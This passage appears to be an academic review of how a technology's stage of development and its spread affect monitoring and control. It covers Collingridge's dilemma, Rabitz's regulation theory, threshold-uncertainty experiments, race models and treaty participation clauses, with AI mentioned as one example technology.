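# How a technology's stage of development and its spread affect whether it can be monitored and controlled

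## Stages of development, monitoring and control: the claims and their terms

Technology governance consists of the laws, treaties, licences, funding rules and professional codes that people use to try to direct a technology and limit its harm. Governing nuclear reactors, engineered viruses or artificial intelligence (AI) requires finding out what is going on and being able to change it. The difficulty seems to depend on how developed the technology is and how many people, firms or states have it. Scholars have written about this since the 1970s, and three claims recur.

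One claim is that early research is hard to monitor but easy to control. A few people working in an ordinary laboratory leave little for an outsider to see, yet a funder or government that knew of them could stop them with little effort. A case in which outsiders easily followed an early research programme, say through its published papers, would show that early research is not always hard to monitor. A case in which a government knew of early work, tried to stop it and failed would show that it is not always easy to control.

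Another claim is that early uncertainty makes it hard for many parties to agree, because they hesitate to bind themselves when they cannot tell what a technology will do or who will profit from it. Rabitz (2025), in *A theory of international technology regulation*, makes a recent version of this claim about states. Talks that stalled while the facts were unclear and progressed once the facts became clear would support the claim. An early binding agreement would count against it, especially if the parties signed because nobody yet had an advantage to protect.

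The remaining claim is that wider spread of a technology's advanced forms enlarges the set of actors who must take part in controlling it. Testing this requires counting the actors whose cooperation a rule needs. Counting everyone who could break the rule would make the claim trivially true, since every new holder adds one. Suppose a million people own a device, but only two firms can make one of its parts. A rule that binds those two firms may be enough, because the part is a choke point, an input that few suppliers control and that others cannot easily replace. The claim is false wherever a technology spreads without increasing the number of actors whose cooperation is needed.

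### Stages, monitoring and control

A technology's development has four stages. In research, people try to find out whether something can be done. In large-scale development, they spend heavily to build a version that works. First use is when people start using that version outside the laboratory or test site, and widespread use begins when ordinary users, industries or armed forces come to rely on it.

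The stages have no sharp boundaries. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, questions whether the electric car of 1990 was a new technology in the way that the motor car of 1908 was, since people could forecast its consequences far better. Research also continues after a technology is widely used, so it is safer to assign a stage to a particular design or capability than to a whole field.

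Monitoring means finding out who is working on a technology, what they are doing and how far they have come. Control is the ability to stop, slow, redirect or restrict that work or its use. Either can exist without the other. A government may read every paper that a foreign research group publishes and have no power over the group. It may also cut off the supply of some material to every group in the world without knowing which of them wanted it, or what for. Verification is monitoring in order to judge whether someone keeps a specific rule, as when police compare the speeds recorded by a roadside camera with the posted limit.

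### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, of the University of Aston in Britain, gave the best-known account of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As Croy reconstructs the argument, people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know that it does or will do harm and are able to change it. Collingridge held that these two conditions seldom occur together. While a technology is young, people could change it but know too little about its social consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, control has become "costly and slow". Collingridge used the example of the car, whose design and use were easy to change in 1908, when nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the dependence on a fuel that would run out. By his own day everybody could see these problems, but they had become very hard to correct.

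*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) gives the fullest account of why control gets harder. The main reason is entrenchment. Other technologies adjust to the one in question, so anyone who wants to change it has to change them too. Competition adds to this, because rival firms or states concentrate on perfecting one design and stop looking at alternatives. Collingridge also blamed what he called dogmatism, in which experts and organisations with a stake in a technology shield it from criticism. In the 1930s, for example, the findings of a single leading authority on environmental lead came to fix an incorrect limit for safe exposure.

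A technology's scale also affects how easily it can be controlled. Collingridge found that high-rise housing, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle shared long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure. Such systems may be cheap to run once built, but correcting a mistake in them takes years and a great deal of money. He also described a trap in energy planning, the "hedging circle". Planners who fear a shortage more than a surplus build for a high forecast of demand, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the growth in demand then seems to confirm the forecast. Later writers use the term "lock-in" for the general result, which is that a technology and its rules become harder and more expensive to change as industries, institutions and habits come to depend on them.

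Collingridge did not think better forecasting would help. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he held that people cannot prove a decision right in advance and can only find and correct their errors. He argued that people deciding about a new technology cannot even list all the possible outcomes. Their choice is therefore not a decision under risk, the case decision theorists often assume, in which the chooser can list the outcomes and attach probabilities to them.

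Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, or "corrigible". A decision is corrigible when people can discover and undo a mistake quickly and cheaply, and the mistake does little damage in the meantime. In practice this means keeping several technical options open and choosing many small units over a few large ones. Where nobody knows what a later correction would cost, it means choosing the option with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if the choice was wrong. He admitted that this flexibility is expensive.

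People often mention the dilemma together with the "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than law can follow. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) blames this partly on citizens who quickly come to expect better tools and partly on governments that have grown dysfunctional. Faster legislation would solve the pacing problem but not the dilemma, because even a regulator who could pass a law overnight would not have known in 1908 what the law should contain.

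### Criticisms and replies

The most damaging objection concerns the cost of keeping a decision correctable. Croy points out that this depends on what it costs to watch for errors, how much damage an error does and how long a correction takes. Nobody could have estimated any of these in 1908. If people could not foresee that cars would pollute the air, they could not have estimated the cost of a system for measuring the pollution. Advice to take the most correctable path is therefore little use to an engineer who has to choose one, or to a firm that has to decide how much to spend on flexibility.

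Collingridge replied that one can judge flexibility from the system alone, without forecasting how it will fare. This is partly right, since the plans show lead times, unit sizes and sunk capital, and a planner can rank designs by them. But the ranking does not settle how much flexibility is worth having, and Croy seems right that this requires some estimate of how bad the mistakes are likely to be. Croy proposes a weaker rule, that at least some of the options under development should be easy to correct. He also thinks that most technologies fall between the two extremes of the dilemma, where people can predict some things and still change some things.

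A second line of criticism comes from the historical record. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, treats knowledge and control as separate conditions and examines how each has varied from case to case. It finds that a new technology need not bring unknown harms. A novel factory process may give off pollutants whose behaviour chemists have understood for decades, and most of the big successes in environmental regulation over forty years involved such well-understood pollutants. Conversely, chlorofluorocarbons were already in large-scale use when Molina and Rowland discovered in the 1970s that chlorine from them destroys stratospheric ozone. The article concludes that a newly discovered mechanism of harm predicts trouble for regulators better than a new technology does.

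The same article counts the operation of nuclear power as a success, although Collingridge regarded nuclear power as the clearest example of his dilemma. It puts the projected radiation deaths from the accidents at Three Mile Island (1979) and Fukushima (2011) at or near zero, though about fifty ill and elderly people died in the Fukushima evacuation. For Chernobyl (1986), it gives roughly 35 early deaths and about 4,000 projected ones. The article concedes that a few decades may be too short a time to judge rare disasters. A low death toll also shows only that operators can run a mature and dangerous technology safely. Collingridge's complaint was closer to the difficulty a country has in giving the technology up, which death tolls do not measure.

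Other critics object to the picture of a controller who stands outside technology and steers it. Johnston raised this objection in 1984, and Collingridge replied the next year that the story of a technology obviously includes its social and institutional side. Genus and Stirling call the reply somewhat defensive. They add that he never explained how to identify the people a technology affects or give them any influence, and that his preference for small steps fits badly with problems such as climate change, which seem to call for large and urgent ones. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, trace the dilemma to assumptions about time, knowledge and power, and note that Collingridge left "early" and "late" vague. They argue that much modern research declares its purposes from the outset, so people can debate those purposes then, even when nobody can forecast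 the consequences.

### Two kinds of ignorance

Collingridge wrote about the problem that nobody yet knows what harm a technology will do. The monitoring problem is that outsiders do not know who is working on the technology or how far they have come. Either problem can exist without the other, but they are easy to confuse because both seem worst at the beginning.

In 1908 car makers sold their products openly, and anyone could have listed them. Only the effects were unknown. Particle accelerators are a starker example. When physicists were building new machines at Brookhaven and CERN, a few experts feared that collisions of heavy nuclei might set off a process that would destroy the Earth, while others thought this impossible. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, nobody could settle the matter authoritatively in advance. Yet the locations of the machines and the people building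 them were known.

The diversion of nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons is the opposite case. The effects of a nuclear bomb on a city are already known, but a government may not know whether another state is secretly taking the material.

In some intermediate cases, the knowledge exists but the people who need it to control the technology don't have it. Demos Helsinki's *What is the Collingridge dilemma* raises the possibility that, early on, only those closely involved in development know the likely uses or consequences. Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, describe such a gap in AI, where many regulators lack the expertise to audit the models that companies build. Monitoring therefore requires the expertise to interpret a technology as well as the ability to locate it.

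The two kinds of ignorance also change differently over time. Ignorance of a technology's effects tends to shrink with experience. Ignorance of activity may shrink when a project outgrows the laboratory and needs large buildings and a lot of electricity, or grow when more groups take up the work.

Collingridge's dilemma doesn't support the idea that early research is hard to monitor. It also gives less support than people often suppose to the idea that early research is easy to control, because Collingridge largely took early control for granted. Liebert and Schmidt remark that he presupposed science to be much easier to control than the market. *Social Control of Technological Risks* supplies some of the missing reasons. Public funders decide which research to pay for, agencies can impose a moratorium, and researchers in a risky field often form a small network in which people know one another.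 These reasons hold for open, publicly funded science. But such a network is also fairly easy to monitor, at least from the inside, which is in tension with the claim that early research is hard to monitor. Neither the reasons for easy control nor this ease of monitoring carries over to a secret programme.

### Dispersion and maturity

Dispersion, or spread, is the number of separate actors who hold a technology or could build it. Maturity is how far the technology has developed. The two often rise together, as they did with the car, but not always. Nuclear power is mature, yet a fairly small number of sites account for most of its risk, which *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives as one reason for its safety record. An immature technology can also spread widely. For example, a company may publish the trained parameters of an AI model while researchers are still finding out what the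 model can do. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download and run this "open-weight" model, so it can have thousands of holders within days.

Using a technology is also different from holding it. ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in late 2022, came into wide use in education, law and healthcare within months, as Currie and colleagues recount, and Italy temporarily banned it over privacy concerns. Millions of people were using the system, but OpenAI kept the model on computers it controlled, so the Italian regulator had only one company to deal with. If each user had held a copy, the regulator would have had to reach all of them to enforce the same ban.

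Distinguishing maturity from dispersion helps explain why control fails. A government may be unable to control a widely used technology because the technology is entrenched, in which case substitutes or compensation might help. The cause may also be the number of holders, in which case the government needs either more parties to the rule or a choke point. A history that records only that control came "too late" does not show which of these was the cause.

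### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models can show that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions, and which of those assumptions it depends on. For example, a model can show whether uncertainty alone is enough to block an agreement or does so only when power is also unequal. Models cannot show that real governments meet the assumptions. Laboratory experiments come closer to showing cause, because the experimenter can change the uncertainty or group size and hold the rest fixed. But the participants are volunteers playing for small sums, and unlike governments they have no lobbyists, rival ministries or secret programmes.

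Comparisons across weapons technologies draw on evidence from actual states with real stakes. They can test whether a pattern holds beyond a single famous case, and whether other features of a technology matter more than its age, such as how easily an inspector can tell forbidden from permitted work or how much unrelated military activity an inspection would expose. But the cases are few and differ in many ways at once. States also choose which weapons to negotiate about, and may choose those where agreement already looked possible.

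Case histories are best at establishing who knew what, and when. One well-documented exception is enough to refute a claim that something never happens, but a handful of cases cannot show how often it happens. Case histories are particularly weak evidence about monitoring, because historians can write only about the secret programmes that came to light, which makes secret work look easier to find than it was.

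Measurements of how fast AI capabilities spread can show how long after the first developer others reach the same level of performance. Developers with similar test scores may still differ in what they can do in practice, and the delay between them does not indicate whether any of them would follow a rule. Technical designs for monitoring AI development can show what an inspector could detect in principle, and at what cost. They cannot show that the inspector would succeed until someone tests them against a developer who is trying to evade them, and they cannot show whether states would let the inspector in, which is a political question.

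## Models and experiments on agreement under uncertainty and among many actors

Rabitz has developed the fullest version of the claim that early uncertainty prevents agreement. He starts from a pattern that legal scholars had already noticed within individual countries. Governments first respond to a new technology with non-binding declarations, guidelines and recommendations. Years later they adopt firmer rules, but these mostly turn the earlier recommendations into law without changing their content. Rabitz wants to explain why the first measures are weak and why the later rules are still unambitious.

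Rabitz explains the weak start as a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from a joint rule but each party does better by leaving the effort to others. Two things make the problem severe while a technology is young. One is that states have very unequal capacities, meaning whatever allows them to produce the technology's benefits and harms, including factories, laboratories, patents and trained people. If a technology benefits its owners and does damage across borders, the few states that have it want rules that let them continue, while their neighbours want rules that stop them. If it produces something everyone can use, such as satellite warnings of natural disasters, the owners think mainly about the cost and other states mainly about the service. Rabitz finds this division in talks on nuclear disarmament, cyberwarfare, the commercial use of space and genetically modified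 crops.

The other cause Rabitz gives is uncertainty about the world, rather than about rivals' motives. Scientists may not know what harm a technology can do, engineers may not know whether it will work outside the laboratory, and firms may not know whether it will be profitable. Governments with different information, or different theories of cause and effect, then reach different estimates of how much they would lose from a rule, and some cannot form a definite preference.

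Both causes weaken with time. Data accumulate, the technology's commercial prospects become clearer, and other countries buy it, copy it or catch up. States can then agree on rules with more legal force, which is what Rabitz means by deeper cooperation, whereas early agreements tend to be too shallow. By this time, however, lock-in has set in, including for the early guidelines. Negotiators build on those guidelines and seldom replace them, so a weak early text can limit a strong later one, and late agreements tend to stay too close to existing practice.

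Rabitz illustrates the early half of the theory with synthetic biology and the late half with nuclear power. In both cases he has to compare the actual rules with better ones that states might have adopted in other circumstances, and this comparison is difficult to check. Uncertainty and inequality also decline over the same decades, so if agreement gets easier, one cannot tell from the history which of them had been holding it back. Rabitz acknowledges that differences between technologies and between treaty designs will produce exceptions.

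### Spread and shared interests

The theory implies that a technology's spread can make control easier in some ways as well as harder. Summarising his argument, Rabitz writes that the preferences of innovating states and other states move closer together as more countries adopt a technology. A state that has the technology, and whose neighbours have it too, could both cause harm and suffer it, so it has reason to accept limits on itself in return for limits on them. Spread may therefore increase the number of parties a treaty needs while bringing their preferences closer together.

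How much this helps depends on what the parties come to agree on. Twenty states that all profit from a technology may want the same rule because they all want a lax one. Even if they all want a strict rule, each still gains by breaking it while the others comply. Rabitz also acknowledges long-standing research on the opposite effect, in which a small group with most of the resources sets up rules that benefit everyone. He thinks this is less typical of technology, but he does not measure how often it happens. Two rivals who alone hold a technology might reach an agreement that they could never reach if twenty others had to agree too. Whether they do depends on whether they fear each other's use of the technology more than they value their joint lead over everyone else.

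### The veil of uncertainty

A different argument, from constitutional economics, is that ignorance can help people agree. The field studies how people choose the rules under which they will later compete. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan made the argument in *The Reason of Rules*, reprinted in Buchanan (2000). John Rawls had asked readers to imagine choosing principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be in society. In Buchanan's version the ignorance is real, because people choosing a lasting rule don't know how it will affect them. The rule will apply to an indefinite number of future situations, and each person will be in a strong position in some and a weak one in others, so a prudent person chooses a rule that serves them reasonably well in both (Liberty Fund, 2013).

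Accident liability is Buchanan's standard example, according to *Magna Carta Club* on the economics blog Bet On It. Hardly anyone knows whether they will one day cause an accident or suffer one, so nearly everyone can accept a rule that is fair to both sides. A long time horizon has a similar effect. Vermeule (2001) points out that a person choosing for distant descendants may be unable to predict anything about them, and so cannot tell whose interests to favour. Young (1989), in *The politics of international regime formation*, asked why states succeed in creating institutions for some cross-border problems but fail with others that look much the same. His model of "institutional bargaining" applies the veil of uncertainty to international politics. Negotiators who cannot foresee how an arrangement will affect their own country have a reason to seek one that every party would find fair.

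Suppose, for example, that two states may develop a weapon. The first to get it gains 10 and the other loses 12, while a ban leaves both at zero. If each thinks it has a 50% chance of being first, each expects to lose 1 without the ban, and both will sign. A state that thinks its chance is 60% expects to gain 1.2 without the ban and will refuse. With these numbers, the ban fails if either state puts its chance above about 55%. Slight overconfidence could push both states' estimates above that level, even though they could not both be right.

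Rabitz's argument therefore concerns uncertainty about what a technology will do, while the veil concerns uncertainty about who will gain the advantage. In the example, both states know what the weapon is worth but not which position they will be in. If they disagreed about whether the loser would lose 12 or 2, the one expecting the smaller loss would refuse to sign even if each had an equal chance of losing. The best time to reach agreement, then, would be when the parties know roughly what a technology can do but not which of them will lead. Such times may be rare, because people often learn what a technology can do from someone building it, which puts the builder in the lead.

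The veil argument is disputed even for constitutions. Bet On It accepts that a veil may apply to some constitutional rules but argues that most of them lock in existing political advantages, citing the US Constitution as evidence. Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals*, a review of Brennan and Buchanan's book, agrees that uncertainty about one's position greatly widens the scope for agreement, but leaves open whether it is enough to produce the unanimous agreement their theory requires.

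The veil can explain why states sign a ban, but something else has to keep them in it once the veil lifts. A citizen who turns out to have caused an accident still has to pay, because a court will make him. A state that has signed the ban and then discovers that it could win the race stands to gain 10 by withdrawing, and usually no court can stop it.

### Experiments with an uncertain threshold

Experiments can test uncertainty on its own, with all the players equal. The best-known ones come from research on climate change, where the parties try to avoid crossing a threshold that leads to disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, recruited 500 students at the University of Magdeburg and divided them into groups of ten. Each player received €11 that they could spend on poker chips for the group, and another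 €20 that they could lose but not spend. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1.00 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total number of chips fell short of the threshold, every member lost €15.

The threshold averaged 150 chips in all five versions of the game, and only the players' knowledge of it varied. In one version it was exactly 150. In the other four, a computer drew it after the players had chosen, from the range 145–155, 140–160, 135–165 or 100–200, with every value equally likely. Before choosing, each player made a non-binding proposal for the group's target and a non-binding pledge of their own contribution.

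The theory behind the game predicts that cooperation will break down suddenly as the range widens. Suppose the group is aiming for the top of the range, where it would be completely safe, and a player considers keeping back one of the expensive chips. This saves €1.00 and forgoes €0.05, a net saving of €0.95. It also raises the chance of disaster by one divided by the width of the range. With a range ten chips wide the extra chance is one in ten, and a tenth of €15 is €1.50, so it is better to buy the chip. With a range twenty chips wide the expected loss is only €0.75, and it is better to keep the money. The two sides balance at a width of 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. In general the dividing line is

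X ÷ (c − b)

where X is the loss from disaster, c the price of an expensive chip and b what the buyer gets back from it. Below the line the players face a coordination problem, in which each will contribute if the others do. Above it they face a prisoners' dilemma, in which each does better by holding back whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone contributed.

The results matched the prediction closely. With a known threshold, eight of ten groups avoided disaster. With the 145–155 range, four groups made themselves completely safe and the other six had at least a 30% chance of escaping. No group escaped with 140–160 or 135–165, and with 100–200 only one group reduced its chance of disaster, by 7%. Trust also declined as the range widened. With a known threshold, 98% of players contributed at least what they had pledged, compared with 80% at 145–155, 55% at 140–160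 and 18% at 100–200. Players still contributed something where the theory predicts zero, probably because the first ten chips were so cheap.

These results support Rabitz's view that uncertainty about the world can prevent cooperation, but they qualify it in two ways. The first is that it matters which facts are uncertain. Barrett and Dannenberg's earlier paper, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), found that players cooperated about as well when they did not know how bad the disaster would be, but that uncertainty about where the threshold lay ruined cooperation. Governments might therefore agree to limit a technology even if nobody can estimate how bad its worst effects would be, provided they know what action would cause those effects.

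The other change concerns timing. In the experiment, narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 achieved almost nothing, but narrowing it from 20 to 10 achieved a great deal, whereas Rabitz describes a problem that eases gradually as knowledge improves. Years of research might then produce no progress in negotiations until the last of it was complete. The formula also implies that wider uncertainty would be tolerable if the loss were larger, because the loss, X, is in the numerator. If the disaster had cost €150, the line would have been at about 158 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg did not vary the loss in this way, so that remains a prediction.

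### Later experiments, and students as stand-ins for states

The Magdeburg students played the real game only once, after practice rounds, whereas states meet repeatedly and watch what the others do. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested a longer game with 240 people, mostly in their twenties, at the University of Western Australia. Groups of six played ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and put $0, $2 or $4 into a common account each round. If the account ended below the threshold, everyone in the group lost 90% of their remaining money. One set of groups knew that the threshold was $120, and another knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Two more sets started with the wide range and received an unexpected warning halfway through, which narrowed the range to $84–$156 for one set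 and $108–$132 for the other.

The table gives the average contribution in each version and the number of groups, out of ten, that reached $120. This was the actual threshold in the first version and the average threshold in the others.

| What the groups knew about the threshold | Average total | Groups reaching $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 9 |
| Between $0 and $240 throughout | $101 | 3 |
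| Narrowed to $84–$156 halfway | $109 | 4 |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 halfway | $124 | 7 |

The first two rows repeat an older experiment by Dannenberg and others, which found averages of about €121 and €101, so the effect of an unknown threshold has replicated well. The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. Its effect on success is less certain, because with only ten groups in each version, the difference between seven and three successful groups could easily be due to chance. Only two of the ten warned groups reached $132 ($22 per player), the total that would have removed all risk.

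Other experiments mostly had similar results. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when players knew the threshold, and groups did worst when they knew neither the threshold nor the odds of its possible values. Groups did better when players signaled early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly. However, *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, a paper about a game set on Mars, notes that some studies find no extra harm from unknown odds, and that uncertainty increased cooperation in one study where two groups faced each other in a social dilemma.

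Inequality has had less attention, but Hurlstone and colleagues describe one relevant experiment, by Tavoni and others. For the first three rounds, three members of each six-person group had to contribute the maximum, which left them poorer than the other three, who had to contribute nothing. When the players could then choose, the rich still gave much less than the poor. Letting players announce their intentions greatly improved the groups' chances of avoiding disaster, because the rich could signal that they would make up the difference and the poor were willing to believe them. Rabitz treats unequal capacity as an obstacle, and in this experiment communication partly overcame it. However, the rich and poor players faced the same disaster, while states with and without a technology often do not.

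Experiments with groups of students are probably good evidence about states' incentives, since anyone who wants to avoid a loss at the lowest cost faces the same calculation over the last expensive chip. They are weaker evidence about how much uncertainty states could bear, because the dividing line at 15.8 chips comes from prices the experimenters chose. The players also knew the exact range of the threshold and the odds within it. For a new technology, nobody could say that the danger begins somewhere between two stated levels of capability, with every level in between equally likely.

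These games model dangers where only the total contribution counts, so one player can make up for another's shortfall by giving more. Cutting emissions works this way, but a laboratory that refrains from making a dangerous virus cannot make up for one that goes ahead. The players also could not punish anyone who broke a pledge, so the experiments show, as Barrett and Dannenberg say, what happens to agreements without enforcement. They think countries have to impose a penalty of their own when a natural threat is too vague to deter them, and they point to the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

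### Knowing how far a rival has got

Monitoring mostly reduces uncertainty about how capable a rival is, which does not always make the world safer. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, model two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Chance determines each state's research capability, and each state chooses how much effort to put into safety. A state's performance is its capability minus its safety effort, so caution slows it down. The winner uses the technology, and the less effort it has put into safety, the more likely a disaster that hurts both sides. The model compares races in which the states know neither capability, only their own, or both. When both capabilities are public, a state that is far behind has little reason to cut back on safety and a state that is far ahead has no need to, which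 lowers the risk. But two states that find they are nearly level will both sacrifice safety to get in front. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how "decisive" the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. Public knowledge is more dangerous than each side knowing only its own capability in highly decisive races between hostile states, but safer in less decisive races. A race in which neither state knows even its own capability is never more dangerous than one in which each knows only its own, because a state is reluctant to cut back on safety when it can't tell whether doing so would help.

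As an example of harmful secrecy, Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build them. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The example fits the model, but nobody has measured how decisive that race was, and Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to quantify. The model is most useful as a warning that inspection before any agreement on restraint may reveal to two close rivals that they are close.

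### The arithmetic of numbers

Larger numbers of actors create a problem even if each one is very reliable. Suppose each of n actors has a 1% chance of breaking a rule, independently of the others. The chance that a given actor keeps it is 0.99, and the chance that all of them do is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one breaks it is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.01)^n

which is about 3% for 3 actors, 26% for 30 and 95% for 300. It passes one half at 69 actors. To keep the overall risk at 3% with 30 actors, each of them would have to be ten times as reliable, with a chance of only about 0.1% of breaking the rule. Time works in the same way as numbers. If the 1% is a yearly chance, then three actors over 25 years present 75 opportunities for a breach, and the chance that there is at least one is about 53%.

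*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) describes how a group of agents can cause harm even when they all want what is best for everyone. Each agent can take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and does so if it judges the step worthwhile. Their judgments contain random errors. If the step is harmful, one overly optimistic agent is enough to make it happen, and a larger group is more likely to include one. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. For example, many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin thought a few would do little harm and imported a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

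In their model, each agent's estimate is the true value of the step plus an error. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each agent has about a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking the step is good. The chance that at least one agent thinks so, and acts, is about 50% for four agents and 58% for five. If the five vote and all abide by the majority, the chance falls to about 3%, because at least three of them would have to make the same mistake.

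Agents can vote only if they know of one another and can communicate. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents who cannot do so should act only if the action looks clearly good, and that it should have to look better the more agents there are. One objection is that progress often comes from people who ignore the consensus. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought it wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones. They concede that more conformity would make things worse in a society already too hostile to independent action.

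Deferring to a vote may also work less well than calculated. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who thought a step was bad may never have acquired the ability to take it. A vote among those who can act then leaves out many of the sceptics. The same problem can arise as a technology spreads, because the first actors to obtain it are likely to be those who think best of it.

### When actors are neither independent nor equal

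Real actors' decisions are linked, because they read the same research, face the same crises and watch one another. Suppose they are tempted to break a rule only in a crisis, which has a 10% chance of happening, and each then has a 10% chance of giving in. Each actor's overall chance of breaking the rule is still 1%, but the chance that at least one does so is now 2.7% for 3 actors, 9.6% for 30 and 10% for 300. It cannot rise above 10%, however many actors there are, because nobody breaks the rule without a crisis.

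This is more reassuring about the first breach than about later ones. With 300 actors, a crisis would lead to about 30 simultaneous breaches, which might end the rule. If one breach encourages others, the number of later breaches also rises, while the chance of a first breach stays the same. The first breach is the one that matters if the danger is a single release of a virus, but if the danger is many states arming at once, a shared crisis may be worse than a larger number of unconnected breaches.

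Actors also differ in capability. Suppose that 3 of the 300 each have a 1% chance of doing the harmful thing, and that the other 297 each have a one in 100,000 chance because they lack some essential part or skill. The overall risk is then about 3.3%, compared with 3.0% if the 297 did not exist. This is why a choke point can keep the overall risk low even when there are many actors. Differences between actors can also raise the risk. If 29 actors have a 1% chance each and a single reckless one has a 30% chance, the overall risk is 48%, compared with 26% for 30 actors with a 1% chance each. Most of the effort should then go into the reckless actor.

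The figure of 95% for 300 actors applies to an unusual situation, in which every holder can do the harm, they decide independently, and one breach is enough. If any of these conditions fails, counting holders exaggerates the problem. A technology nearly meets the first condition when it becomes cheap, simple and usable on its own.

### How many must join, and how much to ask of them

Treaties handle large numbers of states partly through minimum-participation clauses, which keep a treaty from taking effect until enough states have joined. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, could take effect only after at least 55 countries had joined, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Such a clause protects states that join early from bearing the costs alone.

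A minimum participation clause can also give states a reason to join. Suppose ten states are considering a limit. Each member loses 3 by complying, and every state, member or not, gains 1 for each member. A state acting alone would lose 3 and gain 1, so none would do it. But suppose the treaty takes effect only if at least four states join. With exactly four members, each gains 4 and loses 3. If one leaves, the treaty ends and that state gets nothing, so all four have a reason to stay. The other six gain 4 and lose nothing. If the clause requires all ten to join, no state can benefit without complying, and each gains 10 and loses 3.

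The demanding clause looks far better, but it gives every state a veto. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this is the unilateralist's curse in reverse, since one signatory that wrongly judges a treaty to be harmful can block it for the rest. If 30 states each have a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them do is only 21%. If 27 are enough, the chance is 94%. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, for example, needs ratification by 44 named states, and a handful of them have kept it from taking effect. A demanding clause may also be hard to believe. The tenth state in the example knows that if it refuses after the other nine have joined, the nine would still gain by going ahead without it.

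Lowering the requirement from 30 to 27 leaves up to three states outside. That matters little if the harm depends on the total across all states, as with emissions, but it may matter a great deal if any one of the three could cause the harm alone. A clause that names the states with the relevant capability, or counts their share of it, comes closer to what is needed than one that only counts states. But its drafters need monitoring to know which states have the capability.

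The number of members also depends on how strict the treaty is. A stricter treaty may achieve more with each member but attract fewer members, which scholars call the trade-off between depth and participation. Rabitz generally assumes that deeper legal commitments bring larger joint gains, but he acknowledges this exception and says that its size is disputed. If thirty states have equal shares of a dangerous activity and all agree to halve it, the activity falls by 50%. If a complete ban attracts only ten of them, it falls by 33%. But if those ten account for nine-tenths of the activity, the ban removes 90% of it, more than the broader treaty would. Where activity is concentrated, as it often is soon after a technology appears, a small and strict treaty among the main holders could eliminate most of it, if they could be persuaded to join.

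Rabitz's theory gives reasons to doubt that they would, since the holders are the states with the most to lose. One way round this is for states to trade concessions on unrelated issues, so that a country gives up some freedom over a technology in return for, say, better access to a market. Rabitz thinks this sometimes allows ambitious agreements even between very unequal parties. It also complicates the bargaining, and the whole package can fail if any one promise does.

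## Comparisons across weapons technologies

A state that signs a limit on weapons has to find out for itself whether the other signatories are keeping it, whereas in the laboratory games the experimenter counted every contribution. Scholars have compared weapons technologies to see when such checking is possible.

Arming is expensive, and rivals could in principle negotiate the same outcome without paying for the weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that they seldom do because inspections can reveal too much. Inspectors who check a military base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. An agreement therefore needs enough transparency to expose cheating, but not so much that it leaves the inspected state open to attack. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, explains little by itself,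 because a state can show that it is complying by allowing inspections.

### The two conditions for an agreement

In the model, one state might arm and a second state wants to prevent it. In each round, the second state either makes an offer on the issues in dispute or takes a costly action, such as going to war or building up its own forces. The first state decides whether to admit monitors, whether to accept the offer and whether to pay for a secret attempt to arm. If the attempt fails, the first state can try again in the next round. Monitors may miss an attempt, but they never raise a false alarm.

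Under an agreement, the worried state makes more generous offers for as long as it detects no cheating. Leaving out a small discount for future rounds, an agreement can deter cheating if

(p + q(1 − p)) × S ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within one round, and q is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is everything the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is also the most the worried state could offer as a reward for good behaviour. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than if it were punished, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the cheat's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

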